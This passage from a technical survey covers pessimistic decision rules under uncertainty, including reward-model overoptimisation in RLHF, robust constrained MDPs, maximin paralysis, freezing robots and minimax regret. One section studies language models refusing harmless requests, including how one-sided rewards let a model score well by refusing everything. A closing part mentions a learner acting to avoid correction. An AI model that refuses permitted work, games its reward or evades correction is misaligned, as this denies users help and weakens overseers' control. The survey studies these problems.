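The new objective passes the test in the previous section, because adding a constant to every response raises the average reward equally for all policies. But the formula that Banerjee and colleagues give for its best policy fails. According to that formula, the probability of a response is proportional to

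π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/(βσ²)),

where σ² is the variance of its score. Suppose two responses both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4. At β = 1 their factors are 7.4 and 1.6, which favours the more certain response. If we subtract 4 from both scores, the factors become 0.14 and 0.61, which favours the less certain one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a corrected formula:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^((r(x, y) − ν)/(βσ²) − 1),

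where ν takes whatever value makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. If we add a constant to r, ν rises by the same amount and the policy stays the same. The experiments are unaffected, since the training algorithm uses the objective and not the formula for its solution.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can still overoptimise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pessimistic version called PEPO. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and removes each policy's constant by subtracting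 an average over responses to the same prompt. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability it gets from any of these policies.

For a finite number of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee similar to that of pessimistic value iteration, which requires good data only about the benchmark policy. Their experiments measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's. The table gives each method's result at its best point in training.

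| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods are also designed to prevent overoptimisation, but their guarantees require knowing how the responses in the dataset were produced, and that information was missing here. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO needed two ensemble members for the models with 7 billion parameters and three for Llama. Adding more members to the smaller models lowered performance because each member had less data. The main comparisons don't include an ensemble that averages its members, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from pessimism and how much from combining several policies.

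A single reward model can also predict a distribution of scores. Hahami and colleagues describe two methods that use such a distribution. A 2024 method by Dorka learns quantiles of the reward and trains the policy on the lower ones, and a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues penalises the policy when the predicted distribution is uncertain. Both resemble the quantile critics of the previous section, and here too the developer could use CVaR to focus on the lowest rewards.

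As with return quantiles, the predicted spread may reflect real variation rather than a lack of knowledge. If half of users would rate a joke 2 and the other half −2, a policy that maximises a low quantile would avoid the joke even though the reward model has made no error. Hahami and colleagues also warn that ordinary preference labels discard information about confidence, since a choice made with 51% confidence gets the same label as one made with 99%.

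### When does the mean do as well?

If a developer trusts the probabilities the ensemble assigns to different reward functions and wants the highest expected reward, the mean is the correct rule. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging the objective over the possible reward functions gives the same objective as using the average reward. The case for pessimism depends on those probabilities being wrong for the responses the policy learns to produce during training.

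This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, where the mean avoided overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with clean labels but not with noisy ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the rules usually differed little, and the mean was the best or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better for Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models, but the minimum did worse overall. Hahami and colleagues explain that the minimum discards the information in the other scores, which makes it a poor choice for small or highly correlated ensembles.

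Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 school mathematics problems, where they could check the selected answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five evaluators scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 of these, and the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each. The best single evaluator did so for 9, but with so few problems its gap from the mean could also be chance. Even the best rules missed a correct answer on 31 of the 44 problems, so the larger loss came from errors that none of the rules corrected.

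## What happens when the uncertain quantity is a safety constraint?

Developers often keep safety separate from the reward. They give each action a cost, such as the chance of a collision, and set a limit on the total. When the cost is uncertain, the learner has to decide which policies the limit rules out before it can compare their rewards.

### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrange multiplier

A constrained MDP has a cost c(s, a) for each state and action as well as a reward r(s, a). Let J_r(π) and J_c(π) be the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under the policy π. The learner must

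maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A policy that satisfies the limit is feasible.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the best feasible policy may have to randomise. Suppose a careful route earns 2 at a cost of 0.5, a fast route earns 6 at a cost of 1.5, and the limit on expected cost is 1. A policy that always takes the same route has to take the careful one, but taking each route half the time earns 4 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1.

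The usual method moves the limit into the objective. It defines the Lagrangian

J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d],

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the best policy of an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc, so standard algorithms can find it. The multiplier then changes according to

new λ = λ + η[J_c(π) − d], or 0 if this is negative,

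where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

In the example, the fast route has the higher Lagrangian while λ is below 4. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, each update adds 0.05, so the learner takes the fast route and exceeds the limit for the first 80 updates. After that, λ stays close to 4, and the learner may switch back and forth between the routes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends changing λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each value. But the early violations remain, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the Lagrangian method may therefore be unsuitable when safety is crucial during training.

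### Four ways to treat an uncertain cost

Now suppose the learner knows only an interval for each cost. The limit is 1, and the policy must pick one of three actions. The last two columns depend on probabilities, which are calculated by treating every cost in the interval as equally likely.

| Action | Reward | Cost interval | Midpoint | Chance that cost is at most 1 | Expected excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
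| A | 2 | [0.4, 0.8] | 0.6 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 5 | [0.2, 1.2] | 0.7 | 80% | 0.02 |
| C | 6 | [0, 1.8] | 0.9 | 56% | 0.18 |

A designer can treat these costs in at least four ways:

- Requiring the upper bound to satisfy the limit leaves only A.
- Requiring the midpoint to satisfy it allows all three actions, so the learner selects C.
- Requiring a 75% chance of satisfying it, which is a chance constraint, allows A and B, so the learner selects B.
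- Subtracting 10 units of reward per unit of expected excess gives scores of 2, 4.8 and 4.2, so the learner again selects B.

The midpoint is harder to justify for a safety constraint than for prediction, because a cost 0.8 below the limit does not offset a cost 0.8 above it.

The chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. If B's cost were 100 whenever it exceeded the limit, B would still have an 80% chance of staying within the limit, but its expected excess would rise to 19.8 and the penalty would rule it out. Under the penalty, the learner's choice depends on the penalty weight. It selects C if the weight is below about 6.3 and A only if the weight is above 150.

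The 80% for action B also has two possible meanings. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, about one use in five exceeds the limit. If it is epistemic, there is a 20% chance that every use does.

A limit on CVaR, the mean of a chosen fraction of the highest costs, accounts for both the chance and the size of high costs. The worst half of costs averages 0.95 for B and 1.35 for C, so limiting this average to 1 allows B and excludes C. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a distributional critic to estimate CVaR and includes a proof that CVaR gives the multiplier a stronger signal than the expected cost does. The direction of this result is unsurprising, since the average of the worst costs is never below the average of all costs.

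### When the worst models for reward and cost differ

A robust constraint must hold for every model in the uncertainty set. In a robust constrained MDP, the learner maximises its worst-case reward subject to such a constraint:

maximise min_P J_r(π, P) subject to max_P J_c(π, P) ≤ d,

where P ranges over the candidate models. The model that gives the lowest reward need not be the one that gives the highest cost.

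*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small MDP that shows this. We can think of it as a machine that earns 1 for each step it runs and nothing for each step it is being serviced. When the policy requests a service, the machine gets one with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint requires a minimum amount of servicing. The worst case for earnings is 0.75, because the machine then stops more often, but the worst case for the constraint is 0.25.

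The Lagrangian loses its main advantage when the worst-case models for reward and cost differ. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the reward and cost come from the same model, so the learner can combine them into a single reward, r − λc. As *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the robust Lagrangian instead adds two values that may come from different models. The sum is then not the return of any single MDP, so ordinary dynamic programming no longer applies.

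The Lagrangian method can also give the wrong optimal value. For each λ, it finds the policy with the highest Lagrangian value, and then it picks the λ for which that value is lowest. In ordinary constrained MDPs, under mild conditions, the result equals the best reward of any feasible policy. This property is called strong duality, and Ma and colleagues show that it can fail in the robust case. With a discount factor of 0.5, the highest discounted total of servicing that any policy can guarantee is 2/9. If the constraint requires half of that, the best feasible policy requests a service 47% of the time and earns at least 1.70, but the Lagrangian method gives 1.73.

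The gap is small in this example, and it disappears if a single coin toss at the start can decide whether the policy always or never requests a service. But half of the machines would then never be serviced, which the designer is unlikely to have intended.

Gradient methods can also get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two models in which the gradients for the objective and the constraint cancel at a bad policy. It proves that the resulting loss in the Lagrangian can be at least 3γ/[16(1 − γ)], which is about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 when γ = 0.9 and costs are between 0 and 1 per step.

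Their alternative sets a target for the objective and treats it as one more constraint. Each step improves only the constraint the policy violates most, so the gradients never cancel, and an outer search adjusts the target. They tested it on random MDPs with five constraints and limits that some policy could satisfy. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in some settings, while the new method found one in all of them.

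Kitamura and colleagues also claimed that their method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, but withdrew the claim in an erratum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* proves that finding such a policy is NP-hard, and so is determining whether any feasible policy exists. Both results hold even when the uncertainty about transitions is rectangular. With several constraints, the adversary can pick one cost function and apply it in every state, so its choices in different states are no longer independent.

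*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) proposes one adversary for the whole Lagrangian, because an earlier algorithm made either the value or the constraint robust but not both. The value and the constraint are then evaluated under the same model again, but this can hide a constraint violation. In the machine example, the adversary picks a probability of 0.75 whenever λ is below 1. A policy that requests a service 20% of the time then appears to satisfy the constraint, although at a probability of 0.25 it provides less than half of the required servicing. A designer who uses one adversary should therefore also check the constraint under the model that is worst for the constraint alone.

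### When no policy is feasible

Requiring the upper bound to satisfy the limit can rule out every policy. Suppose action A becomes unavailable. The upper bounds are 1.2 for B and 1.8 for C, so neither satisfies the limit of 1. A default action with an upper bound of zero would satisfy it, but the learner would then always choose that action. Roboticists call one version of this the freezing robot problem. Sometimes the default is dangerous too, as when a car stops on a motorway.

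The Lagrangian method keeps raising λ without reporting that the problem has no solution. With η = 0.1, the learner starts with C, and λ rises by 0.08 per update. After 21 updates it switches to B, but B's upper bound is still 0.2 above the limit, so λ keeps rising, now by 0.02 per update. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that, where no feasible solution exists, the gradient drives the multiplier to infinity.

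Dividing the objective by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). After about 4,900 updates, λ reaches 99 and the reward's weight is 1%. The learner would then give up almost a full unit of reward to lower the highest possible cost by 0.01. As λ grows further, the reward matters only for breaking ties between policies with the same worst-case cost.

A worst-case reward objective always selects a policy. If the worst values of two policies are −50 and −60, maximin selects the first, however bad both are. A constraint allows some policies and forbids others, so a slightly higher upper bound can leave no allowed policy, even if a good one was allowed before. Like maximin, the penalty on expected excess always produces an answer, because it has no cutoff.

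A rapidly growing multiplier is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether no feasible policy exists or the learner just hasn't found one. The hardness result above means that there is no generally fast way to tell. One partial remedy is to learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a multiplier, which rises when the policy can no longer keep that state safe. In principle, the learner can then still pursue reward elsewhere when one state can't be kept safe.

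### Conservative safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimism to a learner that can fail while it explores. The cost is 1 if a catastrophic failure occurs and 0 otherwise. Because a failure ends the episode, the expected total cost is the probability of failure, and the limit χ on it is a chance constraint.

Their method reverses the sign of the extra term in conservative Q-learning, so the critic should overestimate the danger of unfamiliar behaviour. A Lagrange multiplier trains the policy against these predictions, and the critic also screens individual actions. Before acting, the learner draws up to 100 candidates from its policy and looks for one whose predicted failure probability is at most

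ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate).

With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, this threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds 3%, the threshold is negative and no true probability can satisfy it. The learner then takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, so it can keep acting when the constraint rules out every candidate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that walks without falling. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Two of the earlier methods also had almost no failures eventually, so much of the benefit came early in training.

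Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Failures still occurred with χ = 0, because the critic was inaccurate at first and could learn about danger only from failures. The average fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. The theoretical bound on the failure probability contains a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore useful only if each policy update is very small or the critic overestimates enough to offset this term.

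### What do robust constraints cost in practice?

Recent experiments suggest that robust constraints don't always reduce the reward a policy earns after training. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated running robot had to keep its cost below a limit at every moment. The robust method trained with random disturbances and earned less reward than the other methods during training. In a test with disturbances, it stayed below the limit and earned the highest reward. But the test disturbances were weaker than those in training (size 1.5 instead of 2.0), so the result doesn't show what happens when real disturbances are larger than the designer expected.

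Ma and colleagues compared a robust and an ordinary learner in a small grid world. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid added a safety penalty of 1, and the expected total penalty had to stay below 0.2. Both learners trained in a grid where every move worked as intended, but the robust one also accounted for nearby models. It learned a longer path that stays safe if the floor is slippery, although each extra step lowered the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner took the shortest path. The robust algorithm's guaranteed bound on lost reward includes a term that grows with the size of the uncertainty set and doesn't shrink with more training.

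*SPiDR* (2025) trains robots in simulation and adds a penalty to the cost of each action, calculated from the next states that several simulators predict. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors, any policy that satisfies the safety limit in simulation provably satisfies it in reality. The penalty also shrinks the set of feasible policies, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting loss of reward. In tests on real robots, the method matched or outperformed standard domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many varied simulators without the penalty.

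Robust methods can still violate the safety constraint while they learn. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) tested two earlier robust methods on a small benchmark. Both started with unsafe policies and took nearly 500 iterations to satisfy the constraint. Such violations may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

The choice of measure can also favour one kind of failure. A policy that never moves may have a perfect safety record. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which sets the cost limit to zero, therefore compares methods on safety only if their reward is positive, and on reward only if they are safe at least half the time. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) instead divides the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, so a method that cuts cost by 40% and reward by 10% scores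 4. This ratio measures how much a method reduces cost relative to the reward it loses, but a method with a high score can still exceed the cost limit.

### Irreversible harm and poor cost estimates

The case for a hard limit is strongest when harm is irreversible. With a fixed penalty, a large enough reward can justify any amount of harm, which a hard limit doesn't allow. For example, if each unit of harm above the limit subtracts 10 from the reward, the learner accepts 5 extra units for any gain above 50. Rigter also remarks that passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured by hearing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes. They would find it more convincing to hear that its designers made it cautious even in unlikely situations, even if that made it slower or less versatile.

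A limit on expected cost can still allow rare disasters. A policy whose cost is 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the next has an average cost of 1, which satisfies a limit of 1. If a cost of 100 means a death, the 99 safe episodes don't compensate for it. A limit on the probability of failure, or on the highest cost at any moment, fits this case better.

A hard limit is much less useful when the cost estimates are poor, because the optimizer's curse also applies to constraints. Suppose 100 actions all have a true cost of 1.5, the limit is 1, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16 of these actions will appear to satisfy the limit. The learner picks whichever of these 16 has the highest reward and is certain to violate the limit.

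*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guards against such errors by using the highest estimate from an ensemble of cost critics, a method it describes as a heuristic. With five independent critics, an action with a true cost of 1.5 would pass about once in 10,000 times, but an action with a true cost of 0.8, well within the limit, would pass only 12% of the time. More accurate critics would reduce both kinds of error, whereas tightening the limit lets through fewer unsafe actions but blocks more safe ones. As with ensembles of reward models, taking the most cautious estimate does not correct an error that all the critics share.

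## When does caution become paralysis?

A policy is paralysed if it keeps choosing the default although available alternatives are better on any reasonable weighing of the evidence. A constraint that no policy can satisfy or a training method that discards successful episodes may cause this. But a learner using the maximin rule can also permanently stop acting even when its intervals are correct and its training worked as intended.

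### When maximin never acts

Such a learner keeps the default forever under three conditions:

- It knows the default's value.
- Every alternative's interval reaches below that value.
- Only acting would narrow the intervals.

If we measure values relative to the default, an interval with midpoint m and half-width w runs from m − w to m + w. Maximin selects an action over the default only if m − w is above zero, so m must exceed w. In the running example, m is 2 and w is 4, so maximin keeps the default. It would also keep the default over an action with a midpoint of 100 and a half-width of 101.

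Suppose an action's value lies in [−1, 9], so m = 4 and w = 5, and the action is in fact worth 4 every time. Over 1,000 repetitions, a learner that acts earns 4,000 and one that keeps the default earns 0. The cautious learner never discovers its loss, because the default reveals nothing about the action. Its interval stays the same, so it keeps making the same choice. It receives the 0 it expected, so it sees no sign of a mistake.

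A single trial would reveal the action's value, so a learner could try it once and stop if the result is negative. This plan yields −1 at worst and 9,000 at best. A maximin learner still rejects it, because −1 is less than the 0 from never trying the action. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because more repetitions raise the best total but leave the worst at −1.

The learner may start to act if one of the conditions fails. If the default could lose 3, maximin selects the action, whose worst value is only −1. If the learner can watch others act, their results may narrow the interval to [3, 5] without the learner trying the action itself. If the learner has another option worth between 0.1 and 0.3, it takes that option but still never tries the one worth 4.

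### Why maximin can ignore all data

A maximin learner may have no use for data, even when they are free. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who chooses what share of a population will receive a new policy. Welfare is W₀ if nobody receives it and W₀ + U if everyone does, and it changes linearly in between. Before choosing, the policymaker sees estimates with normally distributed errors of known variance. These may measure something only related to U, such as the policy's effect in other countries, so even unlimited data might not reveal whether U is positive.

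Their theorem has two further assumptions. First, the new policy must be no better than the status quo in at least one possible state. Second, the lowest possible W₀ among the states where the new policy is no better must equal the lowest among all possible states. The second assumption always holds if the policymaker knows W₀. Under these assumptions, never adopting the new policy, regardless of the data, is maximin-optimal.

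The proof is short. If a rule gives the new policy to an average share d of the population in some state, its expected welfare there is

W₀ + U × d.

In states where U is zero or negative, this is at most W₀. So no rule can guarantee more than the lowest W₀ among those states, and a rule that never adopts guarantees exactly that much.

For example, suppose U could be any number, the status quo is worth 0, and a trial estimates U with a standard error of 1. One possible rule is to adopt only if the estimate is above 5. If U is 10, a policymaker using this rule almost always adopts and gains about 10. If U is slightly negative, there is still a tiny chance that the estimate exceeds 5. The rule's lowest expected welfare, at a U of about −0.19, is −0.00000002. Never adopting guarantees 0, so it ranks higher under maximin. The problem comes from sampling error and not from partial identification,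 since the trial measures U directly. Any finite trial can mislead, and never adopting ranks higher however small the chance of a misleading estimate.

Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if W₀ is also unknown and both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin-optimal. All rules then have the same worst case, so maximin no longer favours the status quo and gives no guidance.

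Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data can leave the sign of U open, no rule, including the no-data rule, has an alternative that is never worse and sometimes better. A rule that adopts the policy more often does better if the policy is good and worse if it is bad. To reject the no-data rule, the policymaker therefore needs a criterion that weighs these results against each other, such as regret.

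### Regret rules that use the data

In 2012, Jörg Stoye found a minimax regret rule for a single imperfect estimate. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extended it to many estimates and to unknowns that can be whole functions. Yata assumes the set of possible states is convex and symmetric, so for every state in which the new policy helps, the set contains a mirror-image state in which it does equal harm.

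The earlier planner has a trial estimate Y with a standard error of σ, and knows that the effect in the target population lies within k of the effect in the trial population. With ordinary rather than squared regret, the rule gives everyone the new policy when Y is positive and no one when Y is negative, as long as k is at most about 1.25σ. If k is larger, the rule divides the population or randomises.

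Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that there are then infinitely many minimax regret rules. They recommend the one that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, because policymakers may be reluctant to treat similar people differently. It gives the new policy to nobody if Y is below −ρ, to everyone if Y is above ρ, and to a share (Y + ρ)/(2ρ) in between. Here ρ solves

ρ = k[1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)],

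where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 1 and k = 2, ρ is about 1.88. The table shows the share of people who receive the new policy in this case.

| Estimate Y | Y plus or minus 2 | Maximin | Rule of Stoye and Yata | Least-randomising rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | [−3, 1] | 0% | 21% | 23% |
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | [−1, 3] | 0% | 79% | 77% |
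| 2 | [0, 4] | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | [1, 5] | 0% | 99% | 100% |

Both regret rules have a largest expected regret of 1, while the regret of never adopting has no upper limit. Randomising helps only slightly here, since adopting whenever Y is positive has a largest expected regret of about 1.05. It helps more when k = 10, where the largest expected regret is 5 with randomising and about 7.9 without it.

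The least-randomising rule can also give everyone the new policy when the interval contains zero. If Y = 1 and σ = 1, it does so for any k up to about 1.46, and at that value of k the interval is [−0.46, 2.46].

A regret rule may still recommend the status quo. Yata applied the method to a programme that had built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso, and asked whether to build more in the top 20% of villages that had missed the cutoff. Under plausible limits on how quickly enrolment changes with a village's score, building them would not be cost-effective according to the rule. This isn't paralysis, because different enrolment data could have reversed the decision.

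### Bewley's inertia

People may also keep the status quo because they can't rank the alternatives. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley described a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Economists call such preferences incomplete because some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. Bewley added an inertia assumption that the person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution in the set.

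Unlike maximin, which favours the safe option, inertia favours whatever the person already has. If a default is known to be worth 0 and an action's expected value lies anywhere in [−1, 9], a person who starts with the default keeps it under both rules. The rules differ if the person starts with the action. Under maximin, the action's value is its worst case, −1, so the person gives it up for a certain 0. Under inertia, the person keeps the action and would refuse any certain amount below 9, because the action is better under at least one belief.

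Maximin and inertia can also differ when the value of the status quo is uncertain. Suppose the status quo is worth 5 under one belief and −3 under another, while an alternative is worth 4 and −1. Maximin switches to the alternative because −1 is better than −3. Inertia keeps the status quo because switching loses 1 under the first belief. The worst-case rule that uses the lower bound on an alternative's advantage also keeps the status quo.

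Incomplete preferences leave some options unranked, and the choice of the status quo comes from the separate inertia assumption. A designer could replace that assumption with another rule, such as having the learner ask a person whenever it can't rank the options.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause studied the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper on navigation in dense crowds. In this physical form of paralysis, a robot rates every path forward as unsafe, so it stops or makes needless detours.

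Interval-like uncertainty is one cause of paralysis. Suppose two people walk towards a robot along a corridor 4 metres wide, each 1 metre from a different wall. The robot allows for each to drift up to half a metre per second to either side. After two seconds, their possible positions cover the whole width, so no path past them is certain to be clear. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion, and notes that some researchers have tried to limit it by controlling how fast the predictions spread or by replanning at short intervals.

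But the same paper cites Trautman and others, who argue that robots can freeze even with perfect predictions of each person's path. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot unless people step aside. People usually do make room, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for this. Narrower intervals can't correct this error, because it lies in the planner's model of how people respond to the robot.

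In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict the zone in which a robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steer the robot around it. They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. Much of the freezing was therefore avoidable, though the result doesn't show how much of it came from wide intervals. Standing still in a crowd also has drawbacks, since the robot can block people's way.

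### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Language models show similar behaviour when they refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Refusing may seem to have a known value, while the value of answering depends on whether the answer helps a student or an attacker. Researchers measure over-refusal with safe prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and 214 from the XSTest benchmark. A language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share of responses labelled as either kind of refusal.

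Refusal rates on benign requests can be very low in developers' own tests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* gives rates of 0.23% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

Results in cybersecurity are more mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous uses, because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. It expects these classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

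Fable 5.1 is the clearest case here of caution in response to uncertainty, since the company widened the margin while it works on the classifiers' robustness and error rate. Other refusals have simpler causes. A model that won't explain how to kill a computer process has probably reacted to the word "kill" rather than considered a range of outcomes. One-sided rewards can also cause refusals, because a model that loses reward for harmful answers but gains nothing for helpful ones can score well by refusing everything. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore adds a reward on harmless prompts that averages a score for helpfulness and a score for not refusing. Benchmarks record only the response, so they can't show which of these causes led to a refusal.

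A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is too cautious. Suppose answering a harmless request gains 1 and answering an attacker loses 50. A model that maximises expected value should refuse whenever the chance of an attacker is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If attackers send 5% of the requests of a certain kind, the model should refuse all of them, even though 95% are harmless. Its caution is excessive only if the 5% or the 50 is an overestimate.

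A comparison therefore needs to include requests that models should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 such requests and runs each five times on 19 models. A model should refuse at least 95% of them. The paper's subtitle states that refusal rate misranks frontier models on biological research prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, notes that measured over-refusal depends heavily on the benchmark, the judge, the mix of prompts and the setting in which people use the model.

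### When inaction is the better choice

There is a good case for inaction when a loss would be permanent and waiting brings information. Suppose an irreversible action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 2. If the learner waits one period, it will find out which value is correct, but a gain in that period counts for only 90% as much. It then acts only if the value is 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 = 5.4. Even a learner that maximises expected value, with no pessimism, should therefore wait.

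The defence fails if waiting provides no new information. By the same calculation, acting later is then worth 90% of 2, or 1.8, so the learner should act now. The permanent paralysis described above occurs only if waiting doesn't narrow the intervals, so the hope of better information can't justify it.

A learner can still be justified in refusing to try an action if the harm might be irreversible. The plan to try an action once and stop risked a loss of only 1 because the learner could go back to the default. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function is wrong. Its designers can correct the reward function immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

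The harm from inaction is uncertain too. Manski compares surveillance with aggressive treatment for a patient at risk of a disease. Surveillance avoids side effects, but the disease may develop or become more severe. Similarly, in climate policy, a moderate cut in emissions costs less now but allows more warming, which could do more damage. The more passive option does not have a known value of 0 in either case.

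Suppose surveillance leads to an outcome in [−8, 0] and treatment to one in [−3, −1]. Maximin selects treatment, because its worst outcome is −3 rather than −8. But if surveillance is the default, the worst-case rule for advantages keeps it, as with the two-armed slot machine, because the advantage of treatment over surveillance lies in [−3, 7] and so could be negative. Surveillance appears safe because it is the reference point, and no longer does when the calculation includes what might happen to an untreated patient.

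### Does minimax regret cure paralysis?

Minimax regret avoids paralysis in the example where an action is worth somewhere in [−1, 9]. Over 1,000 repetitions, keeping the default could miss 9,000, while trying the action once and stopping after a loss can lose at most 1. A learner using minimax regret therefore tries the action, while one using maximin keeps the default.

However, minimax regret can lead a learner to keep the default when several alternatives are available. Suppose action A is worth 5 in one state and −4 in another, action B is worth −4 and 5, and the default is worth 0 in both. The largest regret is 9 for A, 9 for B and 5 for the default, so a learner that can't randomise keeps the default. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 0.5 in either state and a largest expected regret of 4.5. It therefore beats the default under minimax regret, and also under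 maximin if the learner judges options by their expected value in each state.

Turner shows that no rule can do much when the set of possible reward functions is very broad. The analysis uses proportional regret, defined as

(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value),

where the best and worst values are those that any policy can achieve under the same reward function. It runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Unlike ordinary regret, it doesn't change if we multiply a reward function by a positive number, so the arbitrary scale of a candidate can't affect the decision.

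Suppose the set contains a reward function R and a reversed copy −mR + b, where m is positive, and that some policies do better than others under R. Turner proves that every policy then has a proportional regret of at least one half under some reward function in the set. The copy reverses the ranking of policies, so a policy that loses a share x of the attainable value under R loses 1 − x under the copy, and at least one of these shares is a half or more.

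The robot's earlier choice between a detour and a shortcut is such a case, because the two reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders. Either route loses all the attainable value under one function, and choosing by coin toss loses half of it on average under each.

The theorem describes only the worst case, and it assumes that the learner can't find out which reward function is true. It also requires the set to contain two reward functions that completely reverse each other. If every candidate ranks a crash below a late arrival, the set contains no such pair, and some policy may lose much less than half. But a designer who admits every reward function within some range includes reversed pairs, and changing the decision rule won't remove the problem.

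Later correction can limit the loss. Suppose a supervisor replaces the policy with the best one after t steps, and the learner can always return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that the largest proportional regret is then at most

1 − γ^(t+k).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this is about 14%. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic, because a supervisor may not know the best policy and the learner may act to avoid correction. The guarantee also fails if the learner must make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives. For example, if it must pick one of two doors that lock behind it, and the candidates rank the rooms differently, either choice could lose everything attainable. Turner therefore abandons worst-case regret for such problems, and elsewhere in the thesis proposes maximising expected performance over a range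 of plausible objectives.

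## How can a learner stay cautious and still act?

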